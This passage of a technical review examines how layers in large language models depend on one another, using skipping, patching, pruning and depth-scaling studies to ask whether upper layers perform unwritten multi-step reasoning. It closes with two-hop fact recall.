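If researchers skip layer 10 and let the effect carry through all later layers, layer 40's update may change because layer 40 uses layer 10's update directly or because it uses layer 25's, which depends on layer 10's. To isolate direct links, Csordás and colleagues subtract layer s's stored update from the input of a single later layer l and record how much layer l's update changes, without passing that change on to later layers. Repeating this for every pair of layers gives a map of which layers directly use the updates of which earlier ones.

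A three-step chain would appear as a direct link from layer 10 to layer 25 and another from layer 25 to layer 40. These links don't prove that the chain exists, because layer 40 may use a part of layer 25's update that doesn't depend on layer 10. The map can also understate a layer's role. If layer 12 copies a result from layer 10 into another part of the stream, subtracting the original leaves the copy in place.

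Swapping layers gives a rougher test of whether order matters. Swapping two neighbouring layers should change little if they work independently, but it should disrupt the computation if the upper layer uses the lower one's result. Kapl and colleagues swap groups of one, two, four or eight layers and measure the loss in accuracy. Small swaps can miss dependent steps that are further apart. For example, if a model finds a singer in layer 15 and that singer's mother in layer 30, swapping layers 20 and 21 leaves those steps in order.

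### Components that compensate

In every method that removes part of a model, other parts may make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this using 1,209 prompts about facts in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters. They compared two effects of removing a layer's attention or MLP output. The direct effect is the change in the right token's score if every other component keeps its original output. The total effect is the change after later components have responded to the removal.

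For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a component could also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When McGrath and colleagues removed one layer's attention output, a later attention layer often raised the right token's score by more than before. Some later MLPs, which normally lower that score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the loss. So if a layer adds 10 points to the right token's score, removing it might lower the final score by only 3. Researchers who looked only at the output would greatly underestimate what the layer did in the intact model.

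Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this compensation reflects how the intact model already works rather than an emergency response. In their account, some later components already counteract an earlier one, and removing the earlier component also removes the signal they counteract. They varied the strength of the signal in one or two key neurons while four models judged statements true or false. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those counteracted the signal.

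Ahmad and colleagues also show that the value used to replace an activation matters. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 for a true statement and 2 for a matching false one. Setting it to 5, the midpoint, removes the difference between true and false. Setting it to 0 goes past the value for the false statement, which exaggerates the signal that the statement is false. They studied individual neurons and similar small components, but skipping a layer also sets its update to zero, so it may not be neutral either.

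Compensation appears in the dependence grid as a dependence on layer s, because a component that counteracts layer s changes its update when that layer is removed. The dependence is real, but the component may be correcting the final scores rather than performing a further step of reasoning.

### Erasing or replacing one position

Other methods change a single position instead of a whole layer. In residual erasure, Csordás and colleagues replace the residual stream at one position and layer with an average vector computed over many texts and positions. They then run the remaining layers and record the largest change in the probabilities for any answer token. Repeating this at every layer shows up to which layer the answer still depends on the information at that position.

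In the question about Tesla's age plus the atomic number of iron, erasing the position of "iron" at layer 3 should make the answer wrong. Erasing it at layer 20 should have no effect if attention has already copied the number 26 to the last position. If a model worked through a long calculation in order, it might fetch the later numbers at higher layers, and their positions would matter up to those layers. If the positions of all the numbers stop mattering at the same layer, the model probably fetched the numbers in parallel.

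Residual erasure shows the last layer at which the model depends on a position, but the model may still use information from that position in later layers. For example, a model could copy every number to the last position by layer 40 and then combine them there one at a time. Erasing the numbers' original positions above layer 40 wouldn't affect the answer, even though the model was still combining the numbers.

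Causal patching replaces the residual stream with one saved from a different input, rather than with an average. Curth and colleagues used short family stories that stop just before the answer, a word such as "brother" or "uncle". They began with stories containing only brothers and sisters and changed one relation, for example from "brother" to "father", which also changed the correct answer. They ran the model on both versions and saved every activation. Then they ran the changed story again, replaced the stream at one layer and position with the one saved from the original story, and let the model continue.

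To score the result, take the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new answer, and call this difference D. The recovery score is:

(D after patching − D in the changed story) / (D in the original story − D in the changed story)

If D is 4 in the original story, −2 in the changed story and 1 after patching, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so patching recovered half the difference in D between the two stories. Curth and colleagues set negative scores to zero.

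A high score at the changed word means its information has not yet spread to other positions, or the last position will read it directly from there. A high score at the last position means the information has arrived and later layers add little that contradicts it. In layers where both scores are low, the information is spread over other positions or still moving to the last one. Curth and colleagues take the extent of these layers as a measure of how much of the stack the model uses to combine information across the story.

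Patching shows that an activation affects the answer, which a lens can't do, but a low patching score doesn't show that the activation is unimportant. In models that Curth and colleagues had fine-tuned on the stories, restoring "brother" in a story that said "uncle" was much less effective than the reverse. The models had already passed information about "uncle" to later positions, where it remained when only one position was changed.

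The method also works only when changing the story changes the model's prediction. It takes a lot of compute because Curth and colleagues needed one forward pass for every combination of changed relation, position and layer. A five-hop story of 60 tokens would take 12,000 passes in a 40-layer model. Researchers who study two-hop questions also use back-patching, which copies an activation into an earlier layer.

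### Comparing a shallow model with a deep one

Csordás and colleagues also compared two models to see whether the deeper one computes anything that the shallower one doesn't. They used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the deep model's stream from the shallow model's stream on the same text. This required 1,344 maps and took 80 GPU-days. They measured the error as the length of the difference between the predicted and actual streams, divided by the length of the actual stream.

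Csordás and colleagues found that the deep model's layers matched the shallow model's layers at the same relative height, so layer 24 of 48 would match layer 14 of 28. We would expect this if the deep model spread the same work over more layers. If it used its extra layers for new computations, some of its streams should be hard to predict from any layer of the shallow model.

The error measure gives most weight to whatever makes up most of the stream, so a small but decisive result from an extra step of reasoning would barely affect it. Neighbouring streams also share most of their updates, which may explain part of the smooth match between relative heights. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and Csordás and colleagues say deeper models still need testing.

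## What the second half of the layers contributes

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and on most of these measures its upper 40 behave differently from its lower 40. Csordás and colleagues studied this model most closely, using ten problems from GSM8K, and repeated the main measurements on other models. They chose maths because earlier studies had found that skipping or swapping layers affects performance on maths more than on other tasks.

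### The change near the middle

In the first half of the layers, the size of each update relative to the residual stream stays fairly steady. It drops sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers. Part of the drop occurs because the residual stream grows.

The direction of the updates changes at about the same depth. The first layer's update is nearly at right angles to the residual stream, which suggests that it mostly brings in context from neighbouring tokens. The next few layers mainly strengthen features already in the stream, and the rest of the first half mainly erases them. The layers in the second half strengthen existing features again.

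Skipping an upper layer changed the updates of later layers much less than skipping a lower one did, but it changed the model's output about as much. The upper layers therefore matter for the next token but depend little on one another. They matter less for later tokens. When Csordás and colleagues skipped an upper layer only at earlier positions, almost nothing changed at later positions, except for a few layers near the top.

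The logit lens's predictions also begin to converge on the model's final prediction at about the depth where the other measures change. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the lower half of the layers gathers information and may compute new results from earlier ones, while the upper half adjusts the next-token probabilities. If so, the model has closer to 40 layers than 80 for a chain of reasoning steps that it doesn't write out.

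The pattern also appears in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and in the instruction-tuned 70B model. It is weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. The conference version of the paper extends the analysis to the OLMo 2 family.

Qwen 3 32B is an exception. It uses all its layers, and the early ones contribute less than the late ones. Up to about layer 40 of 64, its layers seem to make little use of what earlier layers computed at previous positions. A single layer then moves most of the accumulated information to later positions. Its last layers still have little effect on later tokens, but models clearly don't always combine information in the first half of their layers.

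Models trained on protein sequences show a similar pattern. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the skipping test to several of them. In a model with 15 billion parameters, skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on the layers above. Several of the models don't generate sequences from left to right, so next-token prediction can't be the only cause. Training does make a difference, however. Kapl and colleagues found that models that gained layers during training kept improving up to the last layer, while an ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18.

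### The same computation in smaller steps

The linear maps between Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B matched layers by relative depth, forming a diagonal on a grid of all layer pairs. Csordás and colleagues infer that the deeper model performs the same kind of computation in smaller steps. Hu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from other Qwen 2.5 models, because the larger ones show the same pattern of layer use over more layers.

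The diagonal is evidence about what extra layers add, but it doesn't show how many dependent steps either model takes. Suppose both models find a singer, then the singer's mother, then her birthplace. If the 28-layer model finishes these steps at layers 7, 14 and 21 and the 48-layer model at layers 12, 24 and 36, the maps would show a diagonal. Both models would take three dependent steps, but the deeper one would use more layers for each.

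The skipping results also come from just ten maths problems, and it may be that none of them needs a long chain of computation in the upper layers. Because the scores are maxima, low values are good evidence about those ten problems, but not about computations that none of them required.

The small updates and the weak dependence are not fully independent findings. If an update is a tenth as long as the stream, removing it can directly rotate the next layer's input by only about six degrees. The layers above should then change little, unless one of them is very sensitive to that direction. The upper layers could still pass on a few small but important results. The map of direct links does show some strong connections between particular pairs of layers, not all of them close together.

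### How a late layer reaches later tokens

A late layer can also affect later tokens by helping to choose the token the model writes. For example, if a model has written "5 × 12 =" and a late layer helps it choose 60 over 65, everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. The skipping experiments exclude this effect because they use the same text in both runs, so the text contains 60 even when the late layer is skipped.

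The experiments therefore support the narrower claim that results from the upper layers rarely reach later positions through attention. This is the claim that matters for latent reasoning, because the other route to later positions is through text the model writes. It doesn't imply that a model could do without its upper layers.

He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, tested the two roles separately. They skipped the last third or so of the layers while the model read the prompt, but used every layer for the prompt's last token and for each token the model generated. They compared this with ShortGPT, a method that removes layers for all tokens, choosing those whose output most resembles their input. The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were:

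| Layers used | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers | 68.3% | 79.7% | 68.3% |
| Last 10 skipped for the prompt only | 67.4% | 77.3% | 64.6% |
| 8 removed for all tokens | 65.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and HumanEval tests whether a model can write working code. Skipping ten layers for the prompt did little harm, while removing eight for every token left the model unable to solve maths problems or write code. The comparison isn't exact because the two methods may choose different layers.

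The choice of layers also mattered. In Qwen3-VL-8B, skipping the last third of the layers when processing the prompt lowered GSM8K accuracy from 81.5% to 80.2%, while skipping the first third lowered it to 0.15%. Skipping the last half lowered accuracy only to 78.5%, which fits the division Csordás and colleagues found. But on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine information from several documents, skipping the last half cut the score from 65.5 to 34.7. Some tasks evidently need more layers to process the prompt than GSM8K does.

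The upper layers also attend to the prompt even when they add little to its representation. In the main experiment, He and colleagues still computed keys and values for the skipped layers at each prompt position, using the stream after the last layer they had run. Without these, GSM8K accuracy fell to 2%. So the upper layers at the position being predicted need the prompt's information, but a stream from two-thirds of the way up is enough to provide it.

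With fine-tuning, a model can perform nearly as well when its top layers have no access to the prompt. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with its top eight layers cut off from the whole prompt except the marker at the start of the text. The model averaged 51.2 over eleven benchmark scores, compared with 51.4 for a model trained in the usual way. The average fell to 47.2 when generated tokens also could not attend to one another in those layers. The top layers therefore use earlier generated positions, though the information they read there may come from lower layers.

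A few prompt tokens may need exact computation in the upper layers, even if most don't. *RidgeFill* (2026) presents a method that runs the lower layers normally and then predicts the input to each upper layer from a single layer's stream. This works for most prompt tokens, but the method has to compute the rest exactly, and choosing which ones was the hardest part. Average results could easily hide such tokens.

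### What fails when layers are removed

Pruning studies remove layers permanently and then test the model. Their results about late layers appear to conflict, partly because they score models in different ways. One method is to compare the probabilities the model gives to a few fixed answers, and another is to have the model write out its answer.

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used both methods on the same MMLU questions, removing one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. When the paper compared probabilities, only the first few layers mattered much. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops. In a retrieval task, where Llama 3.1 8B had to find the value paired with a given key, removing an early layer lowered its score by up to 80 percentage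 points, while removing later layers made almost no difference.

Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B sharply lowered its GSM8K score, by more than 50 points in the worst cases. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends heavily on the middle and deep layers. However, layer 35 is the model's last layer, so no later layer can build on its result, and removing it may just disrupt the input to the output head. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing lower and middle layers hurt GSM8K scores most, and removing deep layers had less effect.

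These results are compatible with the upper layers working independently of one another. If a model writes 200 tokens and removing a layer gives each token a 1% chance of being wrong, only about 13% of its answers will contain no wrong token. The same damage may not matter in a multiple-choice test, because the right option only has to remain more probable than the others. A large drop in accuracy on written reasoning therefore shows that a layer matters for choosing tokens, but not that it performs a step in a long chain of unwritten reasoning.

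Errors that build up over long answers are only part of the explanation. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, gave models 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B substantially lowered accuracy, even though the model wrote nothing before answering. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing layer 23 of 28 caused many more unbalanced parentheses in code. At least some upper layers therefore have a specific function that neighbouring layers can't take over.

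Retraining doesn't fully repair the damage either. After removing a quarter of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B, Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers written by the original model. The pruned model recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tasks but only 63% on tasks requiring written answers. In a more favourable test, they trained all the weights on the original model's solutions to GSM8K training problems. Accuracy on new GSM8K problems rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, still below the original 79.3%.

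Much longer training might close the gap. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained on about 94 billion tokens after half its layers were removed. It recovered only about half of the original GSM8K accuracy. The model's developers had used different data and a different way of choosing layers, so this is weaker evidence.

### Why deeper models still perform better

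Deeper models tend to perform better, even if their upper layers mostly make small, independent adjustments. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models, which have had no instruction tuning, on a public leaderboard. They fitted a regression that predicted each model's score from its depth, residual stream width and MLP width. Depth was a highly significant predictor (p < 0.0001), and remained so when they grouped the models by family.

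In the regression, greater depth is associated with better performance among released models, but this doesn't establish that depth is the cause. Developers who build deeper models may also train them on more or better data, and the regression didn't control for training data. Even if depth is the cause, the extra layers may not be adding steps that depend on the results of earlier ones.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, offer an explanation based on averaging. In this account, each of L layers estimates the same overall change to the residual stream and adds 1/L of its estimate. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total error shrinks in proportion to 1/√L. Near the best possible prediction, the extra loss grows with the square of the error, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/L. Going from 20 layers to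 80 would halve the error and cut the extra loss to a quarter, without adding any steps that depend on the results of earlier ones.

To test this, they fitted the following formula to 203 training results from Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind trained to study scaling:

loss = a / m^α + b / L^β + c / D^γ + E

Here m is the width of the residual stream, L is the number of layers, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that no model can remove. The averaging account predicts β = 1. The fit gave 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when the first and last layers were not counted. The formula matched the measured losses to within 0.4% on average, but Liu and colleagues chose its form from earlier findings rather than deriving it. The deeper Chinchilla models are also wider, so the effects of depth and width are hard to separate.

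Liu and colleagues also considered the possibility that the layers form a chain, each taking a small step along a smooth path from where the previous one ended. Neighbouring updates should then point in similar directions, but in the language models they were only weakly related. Liu and colleagues also trained small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer one. β rose to about 3 after enough training when the 128-layer network followed a smooth path, but stayed near 1, as in the language models, when its layers had independent random weights.

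How far each layer turned the residual stream provided evidence against a long chain. If layers built increasingly complex results, simple tokens should stop changing early, but in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, 99.6% of tokens kept turning by similar small angles throughout the middle layers. Most of the rest seemed to be the first tokens of documents. In deeper models, the average turn per layer was smaller, roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Like the linear maps, however, these angles could miss a small but decisive result.

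Liu and colleagues accept that a shorter chain could exist alongside the averaging. Layers may form groups, where the layers in a group do similar work and each group uses the results of the one below. They illustrate this with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which Pythia-12B should complete with "Seattle". They disrupted the tokens of "The Space Needle" and then restored the stream at one position and layer at a time. An earlier group of layers seemed to recall information about the Space Needle, and a later group seemed to extract "Seattle" at the position of "downtown". On this account, a deeper model would have more layers in each group but not necessarily more groups, so its predictions would improve without its chain getting longer.

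Extra depth can also make a model worse if the model has to be narrower as a result. For *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 models with between 17 million and 7 billion parameters. A 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion, meaning it gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average. The deeper model had to be much narrower to have twice as many layers at nearly the same size. This result is consistent with the regression, which compared models of equal width, so the deeper ones had more parameters.

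The two scaling studies disagree about how much depth a larger model should have. Liu and colleagues' fit implies that depth and width should grow in proportion. Fahim and Karim found that with ten times as much training compute, the best width rises by a factor of about 2.2 and the best depth by a factor of only about 1.3. Csordás and colleagues suggest why width might matter so much. If the upper layers don't build on one another's results, everything they need has to be in the residual stream at the same time, and a narrow stream may not have room for it.

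## Whether harder problems use more layers

Even if a model's upper layers mostly refine its next prediction, the model might use them differently when a problem needs a longer chain of steps. Csordás and colleagues derived a test of this from the transformer's structure. If models compose results across layers, higher layers should matter more for problems with longer chains. Within a single problem, the inputs to later steps should also stay important up to higher layers than the inputs to earlier steps. Neither pattern should appear if a model applies the same fixed procedure to every problem.

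### Flat depth scores

For the first pattern, Csordás and colleagues calculated the depth score, which is the average layer index weighted by how much each layer affects later computation. They did this for the five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and for two-, three- and four-hop questions from MQuAKE, a set of questions about chained facts. Each level had 20 random examples. In Llama 3.1 70B, the score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops. The result was the same in Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen 3 models.

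They looked for the second pattern by erasing one token at a time from individual questions. In a basic arithmetic question, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle layers, including those for later parts of the calculation. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, but the upper half of the layers again showed no sign of useful computation. The Qwen 3 models depended on the tokens for more layers, but they did not depend on tokens for later steps for more layers than on tokens for earlier steps. These results are weaker evidence than the depth scores, because erasure misses any later steps that the model carries out at the last position.

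Hu and colleagues tested twelve versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. At each of four sizes, they compared a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a model trained on long chains of thought from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for an everyday text), GSM8K, and AIME 2024, a high-school maths contest.

Their three criteria for effective depth, one based on cosine similarity and two on the logit lens, all aim to find the layer where a model switches from computing new features to refining its prediction. Dividing the effective depth by the number of layers gives a ratio that allows comparisons across sizes. The cosine criterion gave these ratios, with the base model first and the model trained on long chains of thought second:

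| Size (layers) | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (28) | 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.64 |
| 7B (28) | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| 14B (48) | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| 32B (64) | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.73 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio stays roughly constant across size, difficulty and training. They suggest that models trained on long chains of thought reason better because they make better use of longer texts, without computing more deeply for each token.

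In the table, the 14B and 32B models do show a small difference in the predicted direction, with the switch coming three or four layers higher on AIME than on HellaSwag. But the instruction-tuned 32B model shows no such difference, and the logit lens doesn't consistently reproduce it. By the KL-divergence criterion, AIME comes out two layers higher than HellaSwag in the 14B base model and one layer lower in the 32B base model.

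Even a constant ratio would not rule out longer chains on harder problems. The ratio measures where refinement begins, and a model could fit either two or four dependent steps into the layers below that point.

### Family stories with a one-word answer

Curth and colleagues designed a task in which the model has to do all its reasoning before writing its first token. In one story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the text ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer is one of 14 family relations, each a single token. They generated 100 stories for each length from 2 to 10 hops and tested 29 pretrained models on them, from a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters to Phi-4 with 14 billion.

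In most of the smaller models, the logit lens showed accuracy starting to rise at the same layer for every story length, and accuracy was poor throughout. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy started to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. The total probability given to family words also rose earlier.

This fits the prediction, but differences in final accuracy can create a similar pattern. Suppose accuracy climbs steadily from layer 20 to layer 28 on both kinds of story, reaching 90% on short ones and 30% on long ones. Accuracy would pass 25% at about layer 22 for short stories and layer 27 for long ones, even though the model worked through both over the same layers. Curth and colleagues looked at where the curves begin to rise, which reduces this problem, but a small early rise is hard to see in a curve that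 never gets high.

The logit lens can also detect an answer later than the layer where the model computes it. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that trained probes could read the digits of a sum from about layer 24, while the logit lens found little before layer 30. So if the lens detects the answer at a later layer for long stories, the model may have finished computing it later, or may only have taken more layers to put it into a form the lens can read.

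Causal patching showed that information about a relation word moved to other positions at lower layers in longer stories than in shorter ones. On average, it also reached the last position at lower layers. Longer chains thus made the process start earlier. An earlier start doesn't mean that the process used higher layers, but it does leave more layers for combining the relations.

The patching stories are also a poor test of how much depth a problem requires. Apart from the one relation that Curth and colleagues changed, they contained only brothers and sisters, and a brother's brother is usually another brother. The correct answer therefore depends mainly on the one father, mother, uncle or aunt and the sex of the last person, however many siblings come in between. The shift seen in longer stories could reflect the length of the text rather than the number of dependent steps. When Curth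 and colleagues repeated the test with more varied relations, information still left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it no longer reached the last position earlier.

#### After fine-tuning

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, computing the loss only on the answer. In some runs they updated all the weights. In others they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them, and they applied it only to the attention sublayers. All the models learned to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on.

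The clearest evidence that models use more layers on harder problems came from the fully trained models. Their accuracy rose at later layers for longer stories, especially in the larger models. They also used more layers to move information between positions when the chain was longer, and they passed partial results from one family word to the next. The LoRA models also used more layers to move information in longer stories, but according to the logit lens, they reached answers at about the same depth for every length.

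The fully trained models lost their general ability to predict text, while the larger LoRA models mostly kept theirs. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general language model can't use all its layers for one task because some are needed for other work, such as assembling words from tokens in the lowest layers. On stories of 11 to 15 hops, longer than any in training, the LoRA models stayed accurate and the fully trained ones got worse. This may be because full training made the models use every layer for the training lengths, leaving none for longer chains. The longest stories may also contain shortcuts, because the family trees have only three generations and a long chain has to include many siblings.

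Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. When Csordás and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, its upper layers seemed to become more important only for the last one or two tokens before the answer, and the model still seemed to use the numbers in parallel. Models they trained on arithmetic from scratch did use more layers for later steps.

### Repeating layers for hard questions

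*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) tests whether extra depth would help on hard problems. It uses DART-Math, a set of maths problems with five difficulty levels. For each question, a search tries skipping some layers of an existing model and repeating others until it finds a combination that gives the right answer. In most of the models, harder questions more often needed layers skipped or repeated. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that harder questions needed repeated layers more often in five of six models. In the same number of models, most of the questions that the search solved could also be solved with fewer layers than the ordinary run uses.

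These results show that a model can answer some hard questions if it can apply certain layers twice. They are weaker evidence about how much depth those questions require. A question counts as needing a change when the ordinary run gets it wrong. Ordinary runs get more hard questions wrong, so the share of questions counted as needing a change would rise with difficulty almost regardless of why the runs fail. A search through many layer arrangements will also sometimes find the right answer by luck.

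### Why the studies disagree

Curth and colleagues argue that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely, averaged over many answer tokens and used measures that are hard to interpret. In an appendix to the family-story paper, Curth and colleagues applied two of the older measures, the relative size and the direction of each layer's update, to the same pretrained models and stories. The differences between short and long stories were small and inconsistent across model families. This supports their last point, since it shows that the choice of measure can hide a difference even when the task stays the same.

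#### Many answer tokens or one

Averaging over all the tokens in an answer can hide extra depth used on a few of them, because most tokens are easy to predict. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the model's final choice of token was its top prediction. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, this happened at about layer 5 for words such as "the" and at about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Early layers predict common words by default, so some of those early predictions may have been right by luck, but the gap remained when the study used the last layer at which the token rose to the top. If 10 tokens in a 200-token answer each need four more layers than usual, the average rises by only 0.2 layers.

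Harder problems also tend to get longer answers, which can lower the average depth used per token. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measured the share of tokens whose prediction settles only in about the top 15% of layers. When they set GPT-OSS-120B to reason for longer, its accuracy rose but this share fell. They suggest that the model spread its computation over more tokens. In two answers to the same contest problem, the share was 19.0% of 3,725 tokens in the shorter answer and 13.9% of 27,724 in the longer one. The longer answer still had more than five times as many late-settling tokens.

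A more specific problem on MQuAKE is that the depth score leaves out the prediction of the first answer token, which is where the model would need the chain of facts. The score counts only effects at positions after a cut, and Csordás and colleagues placed the cut within the answer. But the model predicts the first answer token at the last position of the question, before any such cut. If the answer is "Stevie Wonder", the score can include the effect on predicting "Wonder" once "Stevie" is in the text, but not the effect on predicting "Stevie". Gupta and colleagues found that the first token also takes the most depth. For three-token answers to MQuAKE facts, Pythia-6.9B reached the first token at about layer 27 on average, the second at about 20 and the third at about 12.

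#### Difficulty, hops and unsolved problems

Difficulty labels are a rough guide to required depth. A MATH problem can be hard because it needs an unusual idea, and HellaSwag differs from AIME in subject as well as difficulty. Hop counts are more precise, but how much depth extra hops require depends on the task. The family stories state every link in the prompt, so going from 2 hops to 10 adds only three rounds of combining links in pairs. In MQuAKE, the facts come from the model's weights, so each extra hop should add a full lookup.

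We also learn little about a model from the depth a hard problem requires if the model can't solve that problem. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* sorted MATH problems by the number of equations. Without a chain of thought, Qwen-32B solved 45.5% of problems with one equation and 15.4% of those with seven or more. With a chain of thought, it solved 82% to 88% in every group, and its average output grew from 558 to 839 tokens as the number of equations increased. On the hardest problems, then, the model usually either fails or spreads the work over hundreds of forward passes, and either way it doesn't have to complete all the steps in one pass.

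MQuAKE has a similar problem. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted how often models answered both the full question and each of its hops correctly. Llama 3 8B did so on 609 of 1,330 two-hop questions and 275 of 840 four-hop questions. At that rate, a random sample of 20 four-hop questions would contain only six or seven that a similar model could solve. Even on the solved questions, the final answer was often readable at a lower layer than the bridge entities, especially with more hops, so the model may have reached some of these answers without working through the hops.

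The family stories have the same problem. The patching experiments included every story where the change altered the model's prediction, even if the prediction was wrong. Phi-4-Reasoning reached about 50% accuracy on 10-hop stories at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where it often predicted a blank to be filled in. Only the fine-tuned models reliably solved the long stories.

### What a decisive test would hold fixed

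A better test would change the number of dependent steps and keep everything else the same. For example, every prompt could list the same eight links and ask where following two, four or eight of them leads, so that the length of the text and the set of possible answers stay constant. These questions require one, two and three rounds of pairing. Matching questions about facts stored in the weights would need one lookup per hop, so the number of layers used should rise more steeply.

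Researchers should use questions with one-token answers, measure at the position that predicts the answer, and compare only questions that the model answers correctly and with similar confidence. But the long questions a model gets right are disproportionately those with shortcuts. The links in each question should therefore form a combination that the training text is unlikely to contain, and the model should know each link separately.

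Researchers should also measure how far up the layers each intermediate result affects the answer. They could replace the model's second intermediate result with one from another question, and find the highest layer at which this still changes the answer to match the replacement. They could then do the same for the third and fourth. If the model builds its answer step by step, this highest layer should be higher for later results, and questions with more steps should continue the pattern into higher layers. If the model uses a fixed procedure, adding steps should not change which layers it uses, and accuracy should collapse once a question needs more steps than the procedure can carry out.

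## Two-hop recall and the first hop that comes too late

Questions that combine two stored facts are the simplest case in which a model should need a chain of steps across layers. For "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the usual account has three stages. The lower layers recall Stevie Wonder at the position where the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" ends. In the middle layers, attention carries this bridge entity to the last position, the word "is". The upper layers then look up Stevie Wonder's mother, and the model predicts "Lula".

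The account may also explain why models can often recall two facts separately but can't combine them without writing anything down. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three large open models succeeded at this on only 37–64% of questions. If a model recalls Stevie Wonder at too high a layer, it may already have passed the layers that store his mother's name, so the second lookup can't happen.

### Testing each hop separately

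Yang and colleagues ran the first systematic test, on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, covering 52 combinations of relations.

To test the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist", and checked whether the original wording gave that token a higher log probability. Guessing would pass half the time. At the best layer, the 7B model passed on 71% of prompts when the song changed and 63% when the relation changed. The 70B model passed on 78% and 76%.

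To test the second hop, the researchers calculated whether pushing the residual stream slightly in the direction that raises Stevie Wonder's score would move the model's prediction closer to the one it makes for the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did for 64% of prompts in the 7B model and 61% in the 70B model, so the second hop, unlike the first, did not improve with model size.

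The 7B model passed both tests on up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% for guessing. This is weak evidence that the two hops are linked, because a model that passed two unrelated tests at rates of 71% and 64% would pass both about 45% of the time. The results varied widely between relations. For 12 of the 52 combinations, the 70B model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts.

In the 7B model, the evidence for the first hop peaked at the last layer when the song changed. A bridge entity that appeared only there would come too late for a second lookup. However, the entity may have been present in earlier layers without the logit lens detecting it.

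### Where each stage happens

Biran and colleagues used a more sensitive method on 82,020 two-hop questions, also from Wikidata. They first removed questions that a model could answer from only part of the question. In the running example, they would drop the question if the model also answered "Lula" to "The mother of the singer is" or "The mother of 'Superstition' is".

They then compared two groups of questions for each model. In one group, the model answered both the full question and the first hop correctly. In the other, it answered each hop correctly on its own but got the full question wrong. After sampling, each group had between 172 and 656 questions, depending on the model.

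They read the intermediate results with a method called Patchscopes, which takes the residual stream vector at one position and layer and inserts it into a different prompt. That prompt contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder, "x". The vector replaces the residual stream at the placeholder, and the model continues the text, usually by naming and describing what the vector represents.

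Biran and colleagues inserted each vector at every layer of the second prompt and sampled three continuations each time. For a 32-layer model, that makes 96 continuations per vector, and they counted a reading as successful if any one of them named the right entity. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, with correctly answered questions before the slash and incorrectly answered ones after it:

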